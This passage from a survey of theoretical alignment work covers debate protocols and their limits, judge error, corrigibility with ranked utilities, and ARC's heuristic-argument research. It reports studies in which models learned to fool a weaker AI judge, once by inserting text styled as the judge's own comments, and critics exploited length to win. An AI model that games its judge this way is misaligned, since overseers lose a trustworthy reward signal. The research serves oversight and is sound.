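If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, being wrong about one of them makes the claim false. A random check might then catch her only once in 50 times, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol instead lets him show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses at once, even if her claim is true.

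To apply this to rules other than majority vote, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Give each sub-claim i a weight t_i of at least zero, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

fbs = min Σ t_i, where Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every set B of errors that would reverse the conclusion

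With 66 supporting papers, any set that can reverse the conclusion contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, and the weights sum to 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each can reverse the conclusion alone, so each needs a weight of 1 and the weights sum to 50. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so the new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate.

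The debaters agree on a limit ρ and a depth d, and Alice answers the main question. Each level then works as follows.

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If her answers don't lead to her own claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

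After d levels, the judge answers the sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

To prove this, suppose Alice's claim is false. Her wrong answers at that level then form a set that reverses the conclusion, so their total weight is at least 1. All the weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He picks a wrong answer at every level with probability at least 1/ρ^d, in which case the judge finds the error.

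With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. Checking the whole argument would mean answering 99³, or 970,299, questions. If the judge answers one question in each of 64 debates, the chance of catching Alice at least once is about 63%. Raising it to 99% takes 293 debates. The number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth, because at ten levels the minimum probability of catching a lie in each debate falls to 1/4^10, or about one in a million.

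Bob has this chance on every individual question, whatever Alice does. An honest Alice also wins whatever Bob does, if she can find arguments within the limit and answer every sub-claim in them. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, meaning it is best however the other plays. This should make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium does.

The gain depends on arguments that can still hold when some of their parts are wrong. When Alice splits a computation in half, both halves must be right, so the sensitivity ρ is 2 at each level. A computation of 2^100 steps needs d = 100 levels, so ρ^d is 2^100, which is no smaller than the number of steps in the original computation. Mathematical proofs have the same problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for claims that rest on many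 uncertain pieces of evidence.

### Limits of a black-box judge

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. For example, 66 papers might all support the claim, or a randomly chosen 17 of them might be wrong and the claim false. Someone who checks m papers finds one of the 17 with probability at most m × 17/66, or about m/4, and otherwise can't tell the two cases apart. When the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, the chance of noticing a difference after m questions is at most m/ρ^d. A checker who is right at least 90% of the time in both cases must therefore ask at least 0.8ρ^d questions, which means at least 52 questions when ρ is 4 and d is 3.

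The bound applies to every argument, not only the worst one. It assumes that the final questions are all different, since one answer could otherwise settle many of them. It also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound even though the judge answers only one question, because Bob has to go through the full argument.

To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how human judgment works. Classical single-prover methods do this by using the code of the computation, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of a person's judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

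Chen and colleagues studied two assumptions that each allow a judge to manage with a single untrusted prover. The first is that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The judge then needs to ask the oracle only one question, if the prover cannot break standard cryptography. This could apply to a database, which a program can convert into such a polynomial, but hardly to a person. The second is that the computation gives the same result even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then spot-check a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. According to Li and colleagues, a computation that meets this condition has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, so their lower bound still applies. Chen and colleagues consider the condition natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse means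 little. Designers could also make a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people.

### Judges who make mistakes

In all these theorems, the judge's answer to the last question is correct by definition. Random mistakes do limited damage. If the judge errs in 2% of answers, an honest Alice will almost certainly lose at least one of 293 debates, so a single loss no longer shows that she lied. But she loses only about 2% of debates, while a liar in the example with ρ = 4 and three levels loses at least 3.5%. With enough debates, someone who knew the error rate could still distinguish an honest Alice from a liar.

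Systematic errors are worse because running more debates does not average them out. Suppose a claim is false because only 33 of its 99 sub-claims are true, and each false sub-claim splits the same way, down through three levels. To win within the sensitivity limit of 4, Alice needs 66 sub-claims to come out true at each level. If the judge is wrong about 33 × 33 × 33 = 35,937 of the 970,299 final questions (3.7%), and those errors fall in the right places, Alice wins every debate and the protocol never detects the error. Without the limit, she would need only 50 true sub-claims at each level, which would take wrong answers to just 0.5% of the questions.

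Alice also chooses the sub-claims, so the relevant error rate is the judge's rate on claims that may have been selected to exploit the judge's weak points. This may be far higher than the rate on ordinary questions. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the human's errors did not depend on a search for her weak points.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured systematic error in people. Each of 369 participants read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, the researchers had slanted one side's presentation without changing the evidence in the story. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Speaking order also affected accuracy, with participants right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke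 first and 41% when it spoke second.

The researchers kept only slanted debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average slanted argument may have less effect than the ones tested. But nobody had trained the debaters to find arguments that persuade people, and such training might make the effect larger.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes.

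### Questions without a formal statement

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson points out in *Theory and AI Alignment* that theorems about interactive proofs assume someone has already stated mathematically what they want to verify. Nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as "this AI will be nice", and he suggests that doing so may be most of the problem.

The oracle model partly answers this, because the final questions can be in ordinary language. But the theorems still require every claim to have a definite answer. They also require every step to follow an agreed rule that gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims have the right answers. In the example of the 99 papers, the rule is to trust the majority. If most of a field is mistaken in a way that no reader of a single paper could notice, Alice can answer every question correctly and still defend a false claim, and Bob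 can't object because he may challenge only her answers, not the rule.

To use debate on a claim about an AI's future behaviour, people would first have to agree on which signs to look for and how many are enough to accept the claim. Debate could then establish whether those signs are present, but not whether they predict the behaviour.

### Experiments with real judges

Most experiments use short debates about one answer, with no recursion and no test of sensitivity, so they mainly measure whether arguments help a fallible judge.

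In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published results from 507 people and several AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the general topic. Individual human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Hearing from a single AI adviser (consultancy) did not help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Each question had two possible answers, so individual judges who read a debate ended up only about 8 points better than chance.

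AI judges gained less consistently. Without any implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers gave copies of one model opposing beliefs and let them deliberate, copies in the minority gave up correct answers somewhat more often than incorrect ones. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

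Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training signal by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When it trained without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text made to look like the judge's own comments. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that won by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong largely prevented this. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

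The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, although short critiques leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

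In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge label answers as correct or incorrect. On programming and logic puzzles, debate improved the labels in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarizing them. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a general rule.

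Earlier experiments, from 2022 to 2024, also gave mixed results. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Quoting a hidden text gives the judge missing evidence, which is easier than helping the judge evaluate reasoning they can already see.

### A safety case built on debate

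A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched one in which debate training helps make an AI system honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, it requires debate to give a trustworthy reward signal and makes further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Unlike a theorem, a safety case has to support its assumptions with evidence.

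The reward signal is trustworthy only if judges are right about the questions that debaters steer them towards. The results of Liu and colleagues and the runs without a word limit are both evidence that current judges do not meet this condition. However, the word limit shows that designers can sometimes fix a weakness they have noticed.

Convergence means that training gets close enough to the equilibrium the theorem describes. Kenton and colleagues tested this by matching players against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the training steps, neither side was clearly still improving, and the two did not seem to be cycling through strategies in response to each other. This suggests that training had settled, but the prover-estimator theorem requires payoffs extremely close to the best possible, and a stable win rate cannot show that they are.

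Exploration matters because a good honest strategy is useless if training never finds it. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although one trained just to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. Persuading this judge of the truth was therefore harder than knowing it, whereas in the theorems an honest debater wins once it reaches a false sub-claim.

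The assumption about obfuscated arguments has the least experimental support. Li and colleagues identified the property their proof needs, a limit on fractional block sensitivity, as an idealized proof should. But someone still has to show that the arguments AI systems use on real tasks stay within a useful limit, and that honest systems can answer the sub-claims in them. Mathematics problems with short critiques test neither condition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write that the full safety case has many other gaps, including systematic human error and information that debaters might hide in the sub-claims.

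## Proofs about arbitrary programs and random networks

Debate theory idealizes the person who judges an AI system, while other results idealize the system itself. Some of these cover every possible program, and others cover a neural network with random weights. Developers need to know about one particular trained network, whose weights are far from random.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on checking programs for properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can give the right answer for every program. "Never outputs a harmful command" is such a property, so no checker can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

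*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem. Suppose someone has a perfect safety checker and wants to know whether a program M ever stops on an input w. They write a new program that first runs M on w and then outputs a harmful command. If M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it is safe. If M stops, the new program is unsafe. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether M stops on w, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program and input.

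*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct way to defeat a checker. A program can contain a copy of the checker, run it on the program's own code, and do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

The theorem does not make any particular program uncheckable, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also points out. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker could approve a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. It would never approve an unsafe program, but it would fail to approve many safe ones.

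### Programs built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from components that provably have a desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it, instead of trying to align an arbitrary program afterwards. This works well for halting, because a feed-forward network and any finite stack of such networks always halt after a fixed number of simple operations.

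Once a system is sure to halt, someone could in principle test it on every input. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, about a million for 20 bits and about 10^301 for 1,000 bits. Filtering the outputs takes less computation. A judge function checks each output as the system runs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty.

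These guarantees can fail when an agent runs a model in a loop. A language model always finishes computing its next word, but an agent that keeps calling the model until it produces a stop signal may run forever. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Rice's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and they must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. The practical obstacle is how long a check takes. A machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and even a program that always halts within a second can have far too many inputs to test. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a check takes something like 2^80 steps.

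The reply gets around the theorem, but it gives developers less than they need. Stacking layers preserves halting, but nobody has a list of aligned components and of operations that keep a trained network aligned. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a similar distinction for agents that an attacker may have modified. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate its safety conditions, but a randomized test can certify safety over a limited number of steps in polynomial time. Rarer failures take more runs to detect. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, 459 independent runs have a 99% chance of exposing a failure. If it fails once in a million runs, the same chance requires about 4.6 million runs.

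### Agreement on many objectives

Nayebi has also proved limits that apply even to ideal agents. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. The agents start with different priors and private information, exchange messages, and update by Bayes' rule. They have reached agreement when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proved that in the worst case the agents must exchange at least on the order of

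M · N² · log(1/ε) bits

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) constructs the worst case explicitly. Each agent privately receives a random number, and the objective is proportional to the sum of the numbers. With two agents, neither can estimate the sum accurately without learning the other's number. A message of t bits can distinguish at most 2^t cases, so the chance of agreement is at most 2ε · 2^t. Agreeing to within ε = 0.01 with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ = 0.05, therefore requires at least six bits. Each further objective uses fresh random numbers, so the requirement grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives.

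This proof counts messages and, unlike many other hardness results, relies on no unproved conjecture. Some of those results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. They lost their support when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The factor N² is less well supported than the factor M. Nayebi adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs. For 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, which gives more than 27,000 bits per objective. But one agent could collect all the numbers, add them, and send the total to everyone. That takes 198 messages of about 15 bits each, or roughly 3,000 bits. In this example the number of bits therefore grows only slightly faster than N.

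### Whether the limits bind weaker agents

Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for fully rational agents with unlimited computation and perfect communication, practical settings "can only be harder". Guarantees proved for an ideal agent often fail for a real one, but limits seem to carry over easily, because an agent with unlimited computation could imitate anything a slower agent does.

The inference is valid if the weaker agents face the same problem and have to meet the same standard, which here is that each agent's estimate must be the correct expectation given its prior and everything it has learned. Agents that fall short of this standard may agree with less communication than the theorem requires. In the example, two agents that ignored their own numbers would both expect the average sum, so they would agree without exchanging a single bit, but both would usually be wrong.

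The worst case also differs from real tasks because its random numbers are independent, so nothing an agent learns about one objective helps with the next. People's preferences, however, are connected. If 100 numbers determined someone's views on a million objectives, she would have to convey only those 100 numbers, though perhaps with more precision.

Even in the worst case, the bound is modest for any list of objectives a person could write. With two agents and six bits per objective, a million objectives take six million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive when the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance when each state of a world with 100 yes-or-no features has its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. This follows only if human values contain that much independent information, which the theorem does not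 establish.

Commenters have raised a related objection, that training on existing text may supply most of the information with little effort. Thirty trillion words or word fragments contain roughly 10^15 bits. Defenders of the bound correctly answer that the bits still have to come from somewhere, but an overseer does not have to supply what people have already written down.

In the earlier version of his paper, Nayebi answers two other objections. The first is that people do not reason by Bayes' rule. He replies that the AI is trying to match what the person already prefers, so the person has every reason to cooperate. The second is that people disagree most of the time without catastrophe. He replies that the required accuracy depends on the task, since running a nuclear power plant needs closer agreement than making a sandwich. Both replies are reasonable, but the second weakens the general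 conclusion, because many objectives may need little or no agreement.

Some of Nayebi's stronger bounds grow with D, the number of states of the world. In one, the number of bits has to grow in proportion to D if each bit of a message shifts the agents' beliefs by a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared prior by a particular method. Agents that share a prior from the start avoid this. As Nayebi notes, Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two such agents need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are.

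Another bound concerns agents that learn about each other by sampling. If two agents' priors differ only by a small amount ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start, or about a million if ν is one in a million. The bound shows that sampling overlooks rare states. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, but to exploit rare states, an agent must also be able to find and reach them. And because each objective lies between 0 and 1, priors that differ by a millionth give expected values that differ by at most a millionth. The difference matters only if a rare state is so harmful that this scale understates the harm, or if an optimizer makes the state common.

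Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the time one protocol takes when agents have limited computation. For two agents, one objective and very loose standards of agreement, the bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits. This does not show that agreement has to be slow, since a better protocol might be much faster.

### Corrigibility with five ranked utilities

If agreement on many objectives is hard to reach, developers can look for a short list that is still useful. Nayebi proposes one for corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to accept correction. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for a corrigible agent: it should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

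Nayebi first proved that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain class. These environments include an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice any ordinary reward. They also include catastrophes to which the reward function wrongly assigns positive values.

He therefore gives the agent five utilities, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and any action with side effects loses at least 0.5 on the fourth utility, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions. Waiting for the human earns 1 on the first utility and acting without asking earns −1, so waiting is worth 20 more after weighting. The agent could gain at most 19 by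 acting without asking (12 from truthfulness, 5 from avoiding side effects and 2 from the task), so an optimal agent always waits.

For a single step, the guarantee degrades gracefully. If the learned total utility is never off by more than ε_model, and the agent's plan is within ε_ctrl of the best, the probability of a failure is at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

A failure means acting without asking, shutting down unprompted, lying, or causing side effects. C depends on the gaps between the weights and is 3.2 in this example. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16%. For a bound of 1%, the errors would have to be about 0.0006 each. Multiplying all the weights by ten would divide C by ten, but it would also multiply the errors in the total utility by ten. ε_model, like the ε in the 2ε guarantee, has to cover the worst case.

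Nayebi extends the result to many steps and to agents that create other agents, with a bound that depends on the mean squared error of each learned utility. An average error is easier to measure, but its value depends on which situations the developers average over.

In the off-switch game, a confident machine stopped deferring to a human who made mistakes. Nayebi's agent keeps deferring because its utility function directly rewards waiting. This leaves the human responsible for stopping harmful actions. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and that his agent is guaranteed to do more good than harm only if the human switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. The agent may also ask too often to be useful.

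Another objection to ranking goals in general is that an agent might ignore the lower goals, because nearly every action has some tiny chance of affecting the top one in the long run. Nayebi's design largely avoids this because the safety utilities concern only the next step. But training on these utilities, as on any reward, may produce an agent with different goals.

### Presuming independence

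The Alignment Research Center works on typical cases instead of worst cases. It wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, even when such behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the failure.

The Center hopes to make this estimate from the model's weights using heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Mathematicians often reason this way informally. The Center's paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* posed the problem of making such reasoning precise. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, one of its authors, about the paper.

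The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives an example from number theory. Let λ be +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd count. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Suppose someone evaluates λ for 1,000 of these numbers and gets +1 for 700. A sampling estimate would be 0.4, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble the sample. A heuristic estimate treats the remaining values as independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. It is therefore the sum of the known values divided by 2^30, or about 0.0000004.

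Either presumption could have been wrong. Mathematicians have long known that the average of λ tends to zero. For the heuristic estimate to be accurate, the values must also cancel about as well as independent coin tosses do. That follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's AI in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the values had not cancelled this well, the Center would have expected to find a structural reason, which it could then have given to the estimator as advice.

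The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 the Center adopted the more concrete goal of understanding networks' outputs better than random sampling allows. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that for every architecture, some estimator based on such understanding does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. The Center already has such an algorithm for the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, when the inputs are normally distributed. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's earlier work on rare outputs, reports that methods using a model's internals also beat naive sampling for those outputs.

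### A coincidence that needs an explanation

Advice of this kind exists only if surprising behaviour has a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the general principle that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

In Aaronson's version of the question for neural networks, a network has 2n input bits and n outputs, and an all-negative output stands for a catastrophe. If each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, any given input leads to catastrophe with probability 2^−n. There are 2^(2n) inputs, so about 2^n of them should lead to catastrophe. With n = 10, that is 1,024 out of 1,048,576. If outputs for different inputs are also independent, the probability that no input leads to catastrophe is about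 e^(−1,024), or 10^−445. So a network with no catastrophic input is very unlikely to have got that way by chance.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* formalizes this as a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and it has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The count is the same as for the network. The conjecture is that some fast verifier, given a circuit and a short advice string, meets two conditions.

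- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

A circuit that flips every bit has the property because an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The advice could point this out.

The advice does not have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest independently of them. The number of different ways to get a forbidden output then falls from about 2^n to about one, and the circuit has the property by chance about 37% of the time. The verifier has to accept the circuits that do. If it cannot distinguish them from the ones that don't, it has to accept those too, which the conjecture permits because such circuits are rare. If the second condition instead applied to every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent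 to NP = coNP, which would mean that all true statements of this type have short proofs.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Center, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure behind the property was obvious. Small circuits have little room for hidden structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, but this does not make the conjecture more likely. The Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. If it turned out to be false, the Center might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

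Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that when a network has no catastrophic input, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". Cryptography gives this worry some support, because most cryptographers believe that anyone can obfuscate a program so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs.

Obfuscation alone does not refute the conjecture. If someone starts with a circuit that has the property for a clear reason and then obfuscates it, the advice could be the original circuit and a record of how they disguised it. The conjecture requires only that this advice exist, even if nobody else could find it. The Center has to find the advice, so it plans to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms.

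### Which random networks behave like random functions

The count assumes that outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, which is false for many random networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when it holds. The answer depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. For very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and

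E[σ(z)] = 0, where z has a standard normal distribution

The proof follows the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs from one layer to the next. If the correlation is 0 at one layer, it is E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²] at the next. For ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0, the mean is about 0.40 and the mean square is 0.5. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. A deep random ReLU network thus gives almost the same output for every input, so there is usually no input that makes all of its output values negative.

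Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU makes its mean zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 and 0.36 over the next two layers and keeps falling towards 0. Tanh also has a mean of zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson restate the conjecture for tanh networks and take no position on whether it is true. Their printed version has only n input bits, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is one, and a random network would have none about 37% of the time. The question should therefore be posed with the 2n bits in Aaronson's description. Their theorem also leaves more dependence between outputs than the corresponding result for reversible circuits does, and making it exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks.

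### From random inputs to real data

Random inputs are another idealization. The *Mike's-Eye View* describes the inputs that matter as something like plausible prompts for a future GPT model, which no formula can define. Studying a model's weights won't show how often people ask for help with homework, so the Center would have to learn this from samples. The Center considers this acceptable because training has optimized the weights to look good, and perhaps to fool people, while nothing has optimized the data that way.

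The simplest case shows what the Center hopes to gain. Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and a model fails whenever its input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.13%. Someone who tests the model on 100 samples will see no failures 87% of the time. If they instead use those samples to estimate the mean, they will typically be off by about 0.1, and can then calculate a failure rate between 0.10% and 0.19%.

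This works only if the inputs are normally distributed. If extreme inputs are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the calculated rate will be too low, however well the Center understands the model. The method therefore still depends on a realizability assumption, this time about the data. The claim that nothing has optimized the data also fails for prompts from people trying to break the model. The Center acknowledges that it has spent very little time on real data, though it now sees a series of definite technical questions where it once had no approach.

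### Random networks and random oracles

A random-oracle proof assumes the hash function is random and has no step for revising that assumption. A heuristic argument also starts by assuming randomness, but its estimate is revised when someone points out structure, so a trained network's departures from randomness do not automatically invalidate the argument. However, someone has to point out that structure, and the Center does not yet have a general way to express or use such advice. The *Mike's-Eye View* says the Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

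The gap between the ideal object and the real one is also wider for the Center than for cryptographers. Designers of hash functions try to remove every pattern so that the function resembles a random one as closely as possible, whereas training adds patterns to a network. A trained language model predicts text far better than a random network, and this is the surprising fact that the Center most wants to explain. The count of catastrophic inputs relies on near-independence between outputs. That property is desirable in a hash function, but it would make a language model useless, because its answers to two versions of the same question would be unrelated.
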